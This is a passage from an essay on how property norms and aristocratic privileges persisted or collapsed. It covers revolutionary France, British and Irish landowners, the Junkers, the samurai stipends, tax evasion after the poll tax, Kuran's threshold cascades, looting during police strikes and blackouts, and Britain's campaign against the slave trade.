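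### Did the poor believe any of it?

Three British sociologists, Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner, attacked the idea that a ruling ideology keeps the poor obedient. Their book *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), which Therborn reviewed in *The New Questions of Subjectivity*, argued that medieval religion never won peasants over to the social order. It mainly helped the landowners themselves, because Catholic family morality regulated who inherited their estates. Nineteenth-century British workers likewise took in little of their employers' philosophy. In the sociologists' view, the poor complied mostly because they had to earn a living. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of an earlier paper by Abercrombie and Turner, argues that it is the dominant classes who accept the dominant beliefs.

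Therborn agreed that rulers do not depend much on their subjects' belief in their right to rule. But he complained that the book defined its target in three different ways and never showed that the Marxists it criticised held the views it refuted. Hill himself later acknowledged that the rise of Thatcherism, the free-market politics of Britain in the 1980s, seemed to challenge the book's conclusions.

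If this critique is right and creeds mostly convince the people at the top, they do little to protect owners from the poor but could still protect them from the powerful. A belief in sacred property could restrain a government of property owners even if labourers did not share it. The French Revolution is a test of this, because lawyers and landowners dominated the assembly that had to decide what to do about feudal property.

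### Tocqueville's puzzle

The French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville noticed that the French Revolution, which set out to destroy what remained of feudalism, began where relatively little of it remained. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, he pointed out that in most German states in 1788, peasants still could not leave their lord's estate, and those who ran away could be brought back by force. In some places they worked three days a week for their lord. French peasants, by contrast, had been free for centuries, and many owned land. The few villages where he found records from 1790 already had between half and two-thirds as many landowners then as in the middle of the nineteenth century, when he was writing.

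Only payments and nuisances remained in France. A peasant who bought a field owed the lord a fee on the sale and usually a yearly due afterwards. In most places he had to grind his grain at the lord's mill and press his grapes in the lord's press. The lord's game ate his crops, and he was not allowed to hunt it.

Tocqueville thought peasants had once tolerated lords' privileges because lords kept order, judged disputes and helped the poor. By the eighteenth century, royal officials and elected villagers ran the parish. The lord was only its richest resident, and he valued his remaining judicial rights mainly for the income. Peasants still paid him but got nothing in return. In England and Prussia, where landowners still administered the countryside, people resented their privileges less.

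Tocqueville's second reason was that French peasants owned land. A tenant can deduct a tithe from the rent he offers, but an owner pays it himself. Tocqueville's comparison cannot show which reason mattered more. In France and the German Rhineland, where revolutionary feeling was strong, peasants owned land and lived largely free of their lords, while in most of eastern Germany they did neither.

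### France: the dues went, most of the land stayed

In the spring of 1789, parishes across France drew up lists of grievances for the king. The sociologist John Markoff analysed them in *The Abolition of Feudalism* (1996) and found that peasants tended to ask for taxes to be reformed but for dues to the lords to be abolished. This supports Tocqueville, because the king's government at least provided some services in return for taxes.

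That July, peasants in several regions attacked the lords' houses and burned the papers that recorded what they owed. The attacks spread quickly, as threshold models of sudden change describe. On the night of 4 August, the National Assembly tried to calm the peasants. The Viscount of Noailles, a younger son with little to lose, proposed giving up feudal rights, and the Duke of Aiguillon, one of the richest men in France, supported him. Other deputies then competed into the early morning to renounce privileges.

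The deputies were more careful when they wrote the decrees. They abolished serfdom, forced labour, hunting rights and the lords' courts outright, because these gave one man power over another. But they treated most yearly dues as rent that a lord's ancestor had reserved when he granted peasants the land. That made the dues property, so peasants had to buy them out. In 1790 the Assembly set the price at 20 times the annual payment for dues in money and 25 times for dues in kind.

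The deputies' belief in property protected the lords in law but did little for them in practice. Few peasants paid the redemption price, and many stopped paying the dues. In August 1792, after the monarchy was overthrown, the Assembly cancelled the dues unless the lord could produce the original deed. In July 1793 its successor abolished the remaining dues without compensation and ordered the deeds burned. Abercrombie and his colleagues would have expected this, since the belief in property had convinced the lawmakers but not the peasants who owed the dues.

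Tocqueville wrote that the French revolutionaries sold "a great portion" of the nobles' land, but later historians usually estimate that nobles lost around a fifth of their land nationally. Losses were heavier in some places. In the northern department of the Nord, Georges Lefebvre found that the nobles' share of the land fell from 22 percent in 1789 to 12 percent in 1802. The state took land mainly from émigrés, people who had fled abroad and often joined its enemies. Most nobles who stayed in France kept their estates, and some émigrés got land back through relatives or agents who bought it for them. In 1825 the restored monarchy gave former owners bonds with a face value of nearly a billion francs, but left the land with those who had bought it.

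So the hatred Tocqueville described explains the loss of the dues much better than the loss of the land, which resulted more from war. Many nobles also earned less from dues than from land. Around Toulouse, dues made up only about 8 percent of noble income, though the share was far higher in some other regions. Hatred also cannot explain why the crisis came in 1789. The king had called the Estates General, which became the National Assembly, because he could no longer pay his debts.

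### Britain: selling up

British landowners faced no such crisis. In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), the historian David Cannadine dates their decline from about 1880, when a few thousand families still owned most of the country's land. Railways and steamships had brought cheap American grain to Europe. A quarter of wheat (about 220 kilograms) cost over 50 shillings in the mid-1870s and less than 23 in 1894. Rents fell by about 25 percent on average and by more in the wheat-growing counties.

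Landowners then lost political power. They had run the counties as unpaid magistrates until elected councils took over most of the work in 1889. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its permanent veto over laws. Parliament, increasingly elected by men without land, also taxed inheritance more heavily, raising the top rate of estate duty from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949.

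Many owners decided to sell, especially after the First World War. The historian F. M. L. Thompson repeated a contemporary estimate that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921. John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that this estimate was much too high. But farmers certainly bought a great deal of land, since the share of farmland in England and Wales worked by its owners rose from about 11 percent in 1914 to 36 percent in 1927.

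A landowner could increase his income by selling. An estate that earned £1,000 a year might fetch £25,000, which would earn £1,250 a year in government bonds at 5 percent. Landowners' titles stayed secure throughout, and no government confiscated their estates, but a man whose heirs had to pay 40 percent of his fortune in tax may not have felt that his property was sacred.

The sales also tested Tocqueville's second reason. English tenants had hardly noticed the tithe, an old charge on farmland that supported the Church. After the war, thousands of them owned their farms and had to pay it themselves. By the early 1930s many were refusing to pay, and crowds disrupted auctions of goods that bailiffs had seized from them. Parliament abolished the charge in 1936, giving the Church government stock in exchange and making landowners repay the state over 60 years. Falling farm prices made the anger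 worse, but ownership seems to have mattered much as Tocqueville said it would.

### Ireland and Prussia

Ireland is evidence against the idea that landowners come to be hated because they no longer govern. Irish landlords dominated county government until 1898, yet in the Land War of 1879 to 1882, tenants withheld rent on a large scale and ostracised anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Governing the county did not make up for the fact that most landlords were Protestants in a mainly Catholic country, or for many tenants' belief that the landlords' ancestors had stolen the land by conquest.

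The British government could have gone on enforcing rents with police and soldiers. Instead it lent tenants the money to buy. Under an Act of 1903, a tenant who paid £20 a year in rent might agree a price of £440. The government paid the landlord that sum plus a bonus of 12 percent, £492.80 in all, and the tenant repaid 3.25 percent of the price each year for 68½ years. His yearly payment was therefore

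0.0325 × 440 = £14.30,

which was less than his old rent. The landlord gave up land that he could no longer manage in peace, and British taxpayers covered the bonus. The offer probably owed as much to the cost of holding Ireland by force as to respect for the landlords' rights.

The Junkers, the landed nobles of eastern Prussia, kept their functions longer than the others. When Prussia freed its serfs after 1807, many peasants had to hand over a third or a half of their land to their lords to become full owners of the rest. The Junkers went on supplying much of the officer corps and administering their own estates. American grain threatened them as much as it did English landowners, but they got tariffs from 1879, which reached 50 marks a tonne on wheat by 1887. They lost their land only when the Red Army arrived. In 1945 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany seized all private estates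 of more than 100 hectares without compensation, and Poland and the Soviet Union took over the provinces farther east. After reunification, German courts refused to reverse the seizures in the former Soviet zone.

### Japan: from rice to bonds

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warrior class, five or six percent of a population of some 30 million. By the nineteenth century most of them had no estates and lived on rice stipends from their lords. In 1868 a group of samurai from the south-west overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, in the emperor's name. Over the next eight years, the government they formed ended the stipends of their own class.

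The cuts began with the retainers of the defeated shogun. Nakamura calculates in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that they had lost about 82 percent of their stipends by January 1870. Total stipends in the domains, the territories of the regional lords, had fallen by 38 percent when the government abolished the domains in 1871. The lords themselves did well, since each received a tenth of his domain's revenue, often more than he had previously had to spend on himself.

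The government also had to decide which of the domains' debts to honour. Its choices, as Nakamura describes them, look like strategic respect. Foreign lenders got cash. Officials quietly let domains repay farmers who had paid taxes in advance, because the farmers might have rebelled. The merchants of Osaka, who could neither harm nor help the government, received bonds or nothing. On average, the government in effect cancelled about 80 percent of the domains' domestic debt.

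In 1873 conscription ended the samurai's monopoly of fighting. In December the government taxed stipends at up to 35 percent to help fund the army that was replacing the samurai. It also offered to buy out anyone with less than 100 koku, paying six years' worth of a hereditary stipend, half in cash and half in certificates like the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. The government extended the offer to larger stipends the following year. About 95,000 people accepted, but many spent the money on living costs.

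An Act of August 1876 made the exchange compulsory for everyone else. The table gives Nakamura's figures for the main groups.

| Annual stipend | Recipients | Bond, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as share of former income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 46–74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 88–98% |

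The terms favoured the poor, but the poor had very little to begin with. The average bond in the last group was worth 415 yen and paid 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen. The 519 people at the top, mostly former lords, could still live like rich men. Nakamura estimates that, across all the groups, income from the bonds and earlier buy-outs came to 42 percent of the 1869 stipends, or about 35 percent after adjusting for price rises by 1878. He concludes that the exchange, despite its formal compensation, was close to outright cancellation.

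The official argument for the Act, which Tocqueville would have recognised, was that the bond between lord and retainer had ended in 1867, so there was no longer any reason to pay retainers. Some samurai agreed. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes Abei Iwane, whose domain had been on the losing side in 1868. In 1874 he wrote a furious letter to the governor of Fukushima, whose officials would not let him give up his stipend. Abei called it unearned income and said that a person who lives on such income for one day deprives somebody else of a day's labour. However, only a tenth to a fifth of samurai in his area were willing to follow his example. In 1877 conscripts defeated a rebellion by thousands of other samurai under Saigō Takamori, who had enthusiastically backed an early plan for abolishing stipends.

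### Which loss did the damage?

What each group kept varied a good deal.

| Owners | Land | Income | Privilege and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nobles | Kept about four-fifths | Lost the dues | Lost tax exemptions and courts, later regained titles |
| British landowners | Kept it until they chose to sell | Lost rent to cheap grain and wealth to death duties | Lost political power, kept titles |
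| Irish landlords | Sold most of it to tenants | Exchanged rent for cash or bonds | Lost local power |
| Junkers | Kept it until 1945, then lost nearly all | Kept it up with tariffs | Lost legal privileges in 1919 |
| Samurai | Had little | Kept about two-fifths | Lost the monopoly of arms and office |

Losing their function hurt the samurai and the French lords, but it explains less about the decline of other landed aristocracies. British rents began to fall about ten years before landowners lost control of the counties. The Junkers still had their functions when American grain arrived, and these helped them get tariffs. But their losses in 1945 were to a foreign army that had no interest in how well they had governed.

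Military power also explains much of the difference in the cuts that samurai suffered. The shogun's men had done the same job as the retainers of the domains and could appeal to the same traditions, but they lost the war, and their cuts were about twice as deep.

Debt is harder to assess. Historians long assumed that the samurai had been growing poorer for generations, but Yamamura, in *The Increasing Poverty of the Samurai in Tokugawa Japan, 1600–1868*, objected that nobody had shown this with figures. Nakamura finds that the domains' debts may have been larger in real terms in 1843 than in 1871, so debt alone cannot explain why the system fell when it did. State finances seem to have mattered more. Stipends still took about a third of the Japanese government's revenue in 1876, which made them an obvious target for ministers who wanted money for an army and industry.

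The form of an aristocrat's claim may also have affected how much of it he kept. The French Assembly entitled lords to payment for dues that resembled rent, but not for forced labour, which resembled mastery over people. British landowners, whose estates anyone with enough money could buy, kept full title long after they had stopped governing. Japanese samurai stipends looked like wages for a job that no longer existed. Some had become saleable, though, and their holders received ten years' worth in bonds paying 10 percent, so their income before tax did not fall. Officials may have thought saleable stipends were more like property. But politics may also explain the terms, since about 92 percent of these stipends were in Kagoshima, home to several of the government's leaders and to the samurai it had most reason to fear.

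## How property norms persist and how they collapse

Japan's government ended the samurai's stipends in about eight years, but habits that people form under a government can outlast it by much more than that. An owner may therefore keep some protection after the original reason for it has gone. Such protection has faded over decades in some cases and disappeared overnight in others.

### A border that vanished in 1918

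The Habsburg Empire governed much of central Europe until 1918 and had a reputation for fairly honest local officials. Its old frontier runs through present-day Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro, and within each country people on both sides have lived under the same national laws for about a century. In *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues compared people in the same country who lived close to the old frontier, using the 2006 survey that Denisova and colleagues also analysed. People on the formerly Habsburg side trusted courts and police more, and those institutions were less corrupt there.

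The researchers also moved the frontier on the map to places where no border had run, to check that the same differences did not appear there. Tests of people's general trust in each other also supported the view that the effect was specific to their dealings with officials.

Bribery can persist as a convention. A driver who expects a policeman to want money offers some, and the policeman takes it. Where drivers never offer, a policeman who asks for money risks a complaint. Either pattern can survive under the same law, and parents can tell their children which to expect.

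One standard doubt about such studies is that nearby places are alike for many reasons, so a map can show a sharp contrast that has nothing to do with an old empire. In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly showed that in many such studies, random spatial patterns could explain modern outcomes about as well as the historical cause did. Parts of the Habsburg frontier also followed mountains, although Becker and colleagues tested for geographic and earlier differences. The survey cannot show what happened between 1918 and 2006, when wars and deportations moved millions of the region's people.

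Trust in courts is also only indirectly related to respect for property. People who expect an honest judge have less reason to seize a disputed field themselves, but the study did not measure whether they are less likely to do so.

### Britain's poll tax

Researchers can learn more from a norm they can follow year by year. VoxEU's *Norms of tax compliance* points out that most tax authorities would not risk damaging compliance for an experiment, but Margaret Thatcher's government created one by accident. In 1990 it replaced a local property tax dating from 1601 with a flat charge on nearly every adult. Students and the unemployed paid a fifth of the charge, but others in the same area owed the same amount regardless of income or wealth. Many people thought this unfair, and campaigners urged them not to pay. A new tax based on property values replaced the charge in 1993.

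In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) used this episode to study how evasion changes over time. They calculated the share of tax that went unpaid in each of the 346 councils in England and Wales between 1980 and 2009. The average was 2.8 percent in the 1980s and between 10 and 15 percent under the poll tax. In the first two years of the tax that replaced it, the average was still 6.3 percent.

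Some councils had more poll-tax evasion than local incomes, politics and housing would predict, and others had less. Evasion in the two groups had been about equal in the 1980s. After the poll tax ended, evasion stayed higher in the first group, and the gap took until about 2002 to close.

Besley and colleagues explain this through reputation. When almost everyone pays, a man caught not paying looks unusually selfish. When many people don't pay, he looks ordinary. An honest payer also gets less credit, because his neighbours cannot tell him from an evader whom nobody has caught. People learn about evasion with a delay, so last year's evasion affects this year's. If λ is the normal rate and β the initial jump, evasion t years later is

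λ + βαᵗ,

where α is the share of the excess that carries over from one year to the next. Suppose λ is 3 percent, β is 10 points and α is 0.6. (The numbers are invented.) Evasion jumps to 13 percent, then falls to 9, 6.6 and 5.2 percent in the following years. If nobody cared what others did, α would be zero and evasion would return to 3 percent as soon as the unfair tax ended.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Councils with more poll-tax evasion did not raise taxes more afterwards, and they were about as ready as other councils to take non-payers to court. Local businesses did not evade more either, so these councils had probably not become worse at collecting taxes. It is harder to rule out that people who had got away with not paying learned how easy it was and continued to evade without caring what their neighbours thought.

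Besley and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, about half of it lost after the poll tax had ended, assuming that evasion would otherwise have stayed at its 1980s level. But the tax before the poll tax fell on owners, while the one after it fell on occupants, including tenants, and poll tax evasion had been higher in areas with more private tenants. Some of the later loss may therefore come from the change in who was taxed.

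Even when nonpayment peaked, people paid at least 85 percent of the tax on average. The norm of paying, which courts enforced, weakened under the unpopular poll tax and then mostly recovered, but the recovery took three times as long as the poll tax had lasted.

### How a collapse can start with one person

The poll tax was visibly unpopular, but some governments look secure until they fall. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), explains this through preference falsification, which means publicly supporting an arrangement one privately rejects, or the reverse.

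In his model, a person chooses between publicly supporting the government and publicly supporting the opposition. He ignores which would be better for the country, because his own choice hardly affects the outcome. He cares about how others will treat him, and he dislikes lying about what he thinks. Let S be the opposition's share of public support, and let x, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly he privately favours it. He joins the opposition when

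F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are what he gains from being known to support the opposition and the government, respectively, and each grows with the size of that camp. N is the satisfaction he gets from honesty, which is greater when his public position is closer to his private one. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. His threshold is the value of S at which he changes sides.

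*Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, illustrates this with ten people. The first two rows of the table show his example, and the third changes one number.

| Situation | Thresholds, in percent | Open opponents |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| The second person's threshold falls to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
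| The same fall, but the third person's threshold is 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

Kuran's model describes a cascade, a rapid change in which each person's open defection makes it easier for the next person to defect. In a group of ten, each person has a threshold, the percentage of the group that must oppose the government before she will. At first only the person with a threshold of zero opposes it, and 10 percent is not enough for anybody else. Then an official treats the second person badly, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, which raises the opposition to 20 percent and brings in the third person, whose move brings in the fourth. This continues until only the last person still supports the government.

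A landlord can likewise evict one tenant who refuses to pay rent or dues, but he may not be able to evict a whole village. Each tenant's willingness to refuse therefore depends on how many others refuse, as it probably did for French peasants after 1789. Tenants who don't complain may be content, or each may be waiting for someone else to act first.

### Why nobody sees it coming

If the second person's threshold is still 20, the societies in the second and third rows each have one open opponent. An outsider could not tell from this that the same rude official would bring down one government and barely affect the other.

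Knowing how discontented people are on average would not help much in predicting whether a property norm will collapse. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) compares two groups of ten in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join first. In the first group, the thresholds are evenly spaced, so each new member brings in the next until all ten have joined. In the second, the process stops at five because nobody left has a low enough threshold to join. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) adds that chance matters in groups of limited size. A disturbance that should die out on average may still spread through a particular group if that group happens to contain someone ready to join at each step.

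Kuran collected evidence that revolutions surprise even people who had good reason to foresee them. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later he was in exile. Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the monarchy's fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. In early 1990 pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected the peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

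After a revolution, people who kept quiet can safely describe their grievances, and late converts have reason to claim they always opposed the old regime, so its collapse seems inevitable in hindsight.

Awkwardly, Kuran's theory fits both governments that fall suddenly and governments that never fall. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested the theory in a computer simulation and found that cascades were rare but sweeping, and depended on how much people knew about the whole society. A simulation can show that the theory is consistent, but not that people behave as the theory assumes.

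### Leipzig, a naming game and Riyadh

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany. Several thousand people marched on 25 September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October, and several hundred thousand by early November. This growth resembles Kuran's ladder, but Lohmann emphasised information more than safety. Onlookers learn little from a march of known radicals, but seeing many ordinary people march suggests to them that discontent is widespread. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that even a small protest can reveal strong opposition if it is larger than people expected.

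Lohmann studied the marches up to 1991 and found five separate waves. A simple threshold model does not explain why turnout fell as well as rose, because in that model each march should make the next one safer. The declines are easier to explain if people stopped marching once the marches no longer revealed anything new. But her evidence cannot rule out safety as a motive, since everyone in Leipzig also learned that the authorities had not shot at the marchers on 9 October.

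In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and his colleagues deliberately produced a cascade. They had 194 people in ten online groups play a game in which random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. Players earned money if their names matched, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were told to keep using a different name. The old name survived in groups where these people made up less than a quarter of the members, but where they made up about a quarter or more, most of the other players switched.

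A quarter is not a general threshold for overturning conventions, because in the researchers' model the figure depends on how many past encounters people take into account. Names are also unusually easy to change, since nobody loses anything when a group adopts a new name for a face. A new rule about who owns a field takes something from its present owner, who will resist.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a norm with more at stake in Saudi Arabia, where husbands had considerable say over whether their wives worked. They questioned 500 young married men in Riyadh, and 87 percent privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing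 his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. A few months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other men's wives.

A norm can last partly because people are wrong about what others believe, and learning the truth can weaken it. The same could happen to a property norm that people uphold only because they think their neighbours believe in it. But if people wrongly think that everyone else wants to confiscate a fortune, an accurate poll might help the owner by making them more willing to object.

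A publicly known grievance does not necessarily start a cascade. Russians openly told interviewers that they wanted privatization revised, yet most tycoons kept their companies for years. A tenant can stop paying rent alone, and a shopper can steal a radio, but no ordinary citizen can take over an oil field. Cascades therefore threaten holdings that many people can each take a piece of or stop paying for. For larger holdings, the people who might defect are officials, soldiers and record keepers.

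### When the police stop work

Granovetter (1978), whose threshold model Kuran built on, used riots as his main example. Joining a riot gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. Suppose they can arrest 20 looters in a night, each looter takes goods worth $100, and an arrest costs him the equivalent of $1,000. If n people loot, and n is at least 20, each expects to lose

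1,000 × 20 / n.

This is less than $100 only when n is above 200. With the same number of police, a city can be stable with no looters, because anyone who starts alone will be caught, or stable for the night with a thousand. A norm against theft helps the police by keeping the number of thieves below the level at which the police lose control.

On 7 October 1969, Montreal's police went on strike for about sixteen hours. Robbers raided several banks. That evening taxi drivers attacked the garage of Murray Hill, a limousine company whose airport privileges they had resented for years. Crowds then moved through the city centre, smashing windows and looting about a hundred shops. Two men died, and the army came in.

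In December 2013, police in the Argentine city of Córdoba went on strike over pay, and looters attacked hundreds of shops. The provincial government quickly agreed to a large pay rise. Police in most other provinces then made similar demands, and looting spread to several of those provinces. At least ten people died. The police had an interest in showing how badly people needed them, and some officials accused them of encouraging the looters. If they did, the strikes are poor evidence of how people behave when police are merely absent.

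These cases are famous because they went badly. In 1983 the sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl examined police strikes in eleven American cities during the 1970s and found no consistent rise in reported crime. People may report fewer crimes when they expect no police to come, and in some cities supervisors or other forces kept patrolling. Still, if fear of the police were all that kept people from stealing, the increase should have been obvious. In Montreal too, only a small minority of the more than one million inhabitants looted.

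### Why disasters usually bring less looting

Earthquakes and floods leave shops and houses unguarded, yet sociologists have usually found little looting after them. Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli compared disasters with the American riots of the 1960s. After disasters, the few looters tended to be outsiders who acted alone and in secret, and local people condemned them. In the riots, looters were mostly local people who acted openly in groups, with some support from their neighbours. Dynes and Quarantelli concluded that rioters had temporarily changed the shared rules about who could take what.

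In the inequality R + O + I > G, floods and riots both reduce R, the deterrent from the owner, when he and those who guard his property cannot respond. After a flood, O, the deterrent from other people, often remains high because neighbours are outdoors, helping each other and watching each other's houses, and a stranger carrying a television stands out. In a riot, he is one of hundreds, and onlookers may join in. Seeing others steal may also lower I, the inner deterrent, if a person starts to think that someone will take the goods anyway.

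Some disasters lead to looting. After Hurricane Hugo struck the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, many residents looted shops, and some policemen joined them. Quarantelli attributed the looting to extreme damage, a weak police force and sharp inequality. Crowds also looted supermarkets in the Chilean city of Concepción after the 2010 earthquake.

New York's blackouts come closer to a controlled comparison, because the same city lost power several times. It had very little looting in November 1965 or August 2003. In July 1977, looters hit about 1,600 shops, and police arrested more than 3,700 people. Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter, who studied the 1977 looting, found that experienced criminals began it within minutes. Teenagers joined them, followed later by otherwise ordinary residents, some of whom had jobs. A threshold model would predict this order.

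New Yorkers were poorer and more bitter in 1977 than in 1965, so grievance may explain why more people had low thresholds. But the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 also began earlier in the day, in the afternoon or early evening, when many shopkeepers were still in their shops. The 1977 blackout began at about half past nine on a hot night, after most of them had gone home.

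## Whether legitimacy has force of its own or follows power

During the New York blackouts of 1965 and 2003, shopkeepers may have prevented more looting by standing in their shops than beliefs about property did. Some theorists make a similar claim about property in general. They think beliefs about who rightfully owns what are epiphenomenal, meaning that the balance of power produces them and they have no effects of their own.

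### The case against beliefs

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong decide which beliefs about ownership spread, because they control the schools, churches and courts.
2. When power shifts, the beliefs shift too.
3. So anyone who knows the balance of power can already predict who will keep what, and learning what people believe would not improve the prediction.

In the inequality R + O + I > G, this amounts to claiming that O and I fall whenever R does. Once an owner could no longer defend himself, bystanders would soon stop minding if someone robbed him, and the robber would feel no guilt.

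Karl Marx applied the idea to classes. He argued in 1859 that law, politics and ideas form a superstructure resting on an economic base. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) describes this view as extremely influential among scholars of culture. On this theory, a mill owner may sincerely believe that property is sacred, but he believes it because it suits his class. Realists, who study relations between states, are more cynical. They expect states to pursue security and wealth, and *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) notes that they suspect a moral justification for a foreign policy is a cover for self-interest. In an economist's version of the idea, Umbeck models armed miners whose rules match the result a fight would have had.

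The strong do not control beliefs as fully as the first premise requires. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner argued that ruling ideologies mainly convince the rulers themselves. If so, these ideologies may also restrain the rulers. Beliefs also spread from people with little power. Quakers, for example, began the campaign against the British slave trade while English law barred them from most public offices.

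The second premise is often true, but beliefs can also shift power. A king is powerful only while his soldiers and tax collectors obey him, and they obey partly because they think he has a right to rule. Hume pointed out in another essay that the governed always outnumber their governors, so the governors have only opinion to support them. Beliefs can also take a long time to change after power shifts, and may protect people in the meantime.

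Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A landlord may pay a priest to preach that property is sacred, and his grandson may later leave a widow's field alone because he believes the sermon. The grandson's belief would then protect the widow even though power produced it. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels conceded late in life that ideas also affect the economy, and Weber gave them a larger role.

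These objections leave open the weaker claim that beliefs restrain the strong so little, or so briefly, that one can safely ignore them. Testing this claim requires cases in which a norm makes the strong give up something substantial, or continues to protect people after they have lost power.

### Sixty years against the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves. British ships had carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies relied on slave labour to produce 55 percent of the world's sugar. Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trade through treaties, bribes, naval patrols and, in 1850, a short undeclared war against Brazil.

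Kaufmann and Pape estimated what this cost Britain between 1808 and 1867.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
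| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |

They put the total at 1.78 percent, although the items in their table add up to 1.95. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease.

By comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in untied aid, which the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods. Norway, the most generous donor, gave about 0.81 percent. But the first two items in the table, the direct costs of suppression and compensation, come to only 0.14 percent. Nearly all the remaining cost rests on estimates of how much business Britain would have done, and how cheap its sugar would have been, if it had continued the slave trade. Someone who doubts those estimates could conclude that the campaign cost less than modern aid.

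Still, many people supported abolition even though they expected to lose money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they thought they would lose exports to Africa.

Kaufmann and Pape found little support for two explanations of the patrols. French and American observers suspected that they were an excuse to control the seas, and a realist might add that Britain, having given up the slave trade, wanted to deny slaves to its competitors. But the navy's West African bases were thousands of miles from the important sea routes, and British searches of French ships damaged relations with France. By the late 1830s, cutting off slaves to Cuba and Brazil mostly made sugar more expensive for British consumers. The West Indian planters would have gained from that, but they no longer had any political influence.

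National prestige is a more plausible selfish motive. Blackburn writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that in 1807 Parliament knew Congress would probably soon end American slave imports, and wanted to deny the Americans the moral credit. But abolition brings a country prestige only if other people think the slave trade is wrong. Their beliefs then affect what the government does, which would be impossible if the epiphenomenal argument were right.

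Britain also kept up its naval patrols against the slave trade for decades without much success. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a paper on the patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but the trade fell sharply only after Brazil passed a law against it in 1850. The patrols peaked around that time at more than 14 percent of the fleet. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main reason MPs voted to keep the patrols.

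### Why a minority got its way

Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign mainly to Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Many of them feared that God would punish the whole country for slavery, and they associated slaveholders with the aristocrats and bishops who restricted their own rights. The three largest Dissenting churches included only about 6 percent of English adults in the mid-1830s. But after Parliament extended the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, and the gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that.

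Governments therefore found it safer to continue the campaign than to abandon it. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to stop taxing foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from British colonies. Much of the foreign sugar came from slave plantations. Thirty-three Whig MPs deserted the government over this, and it fell.

The Dissenters' votes explain why they won, and a defender of the epiphenomenal argument could reply that power therefore explains the result. But having votes does not explain why the Dissenters used them to help people in Africa and Brazil, even though doing so left them somewhat worse off.

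Figueroa and Fouka also find that economic interest explains only part of the support for abolition. Parishes where industry was growing sent Parliament more petitions against slavery, and in 1833 MPs with industrial interests were more likely to vote against the slaveholders. These MPs had little to lose, since only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to slave plantations, compared with 30 percent of MPs with merchant interests. But industrialists also talked more about harm and fairness than other MPs did, including in debates unrelated to slavery. Titled MPs were somewhat less favourable to abolition than other MPs even though only 7 percent of them had links to slave ownership, but this difference was not statistically significant.

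Industrialisation seems to have helped determine whose values Parliament acted on. Beliefs did shift with power, consistent with the second premise, but the rising group had its own moral views and did not merely adopt whatever suited it.

### Was slavery already in decline?

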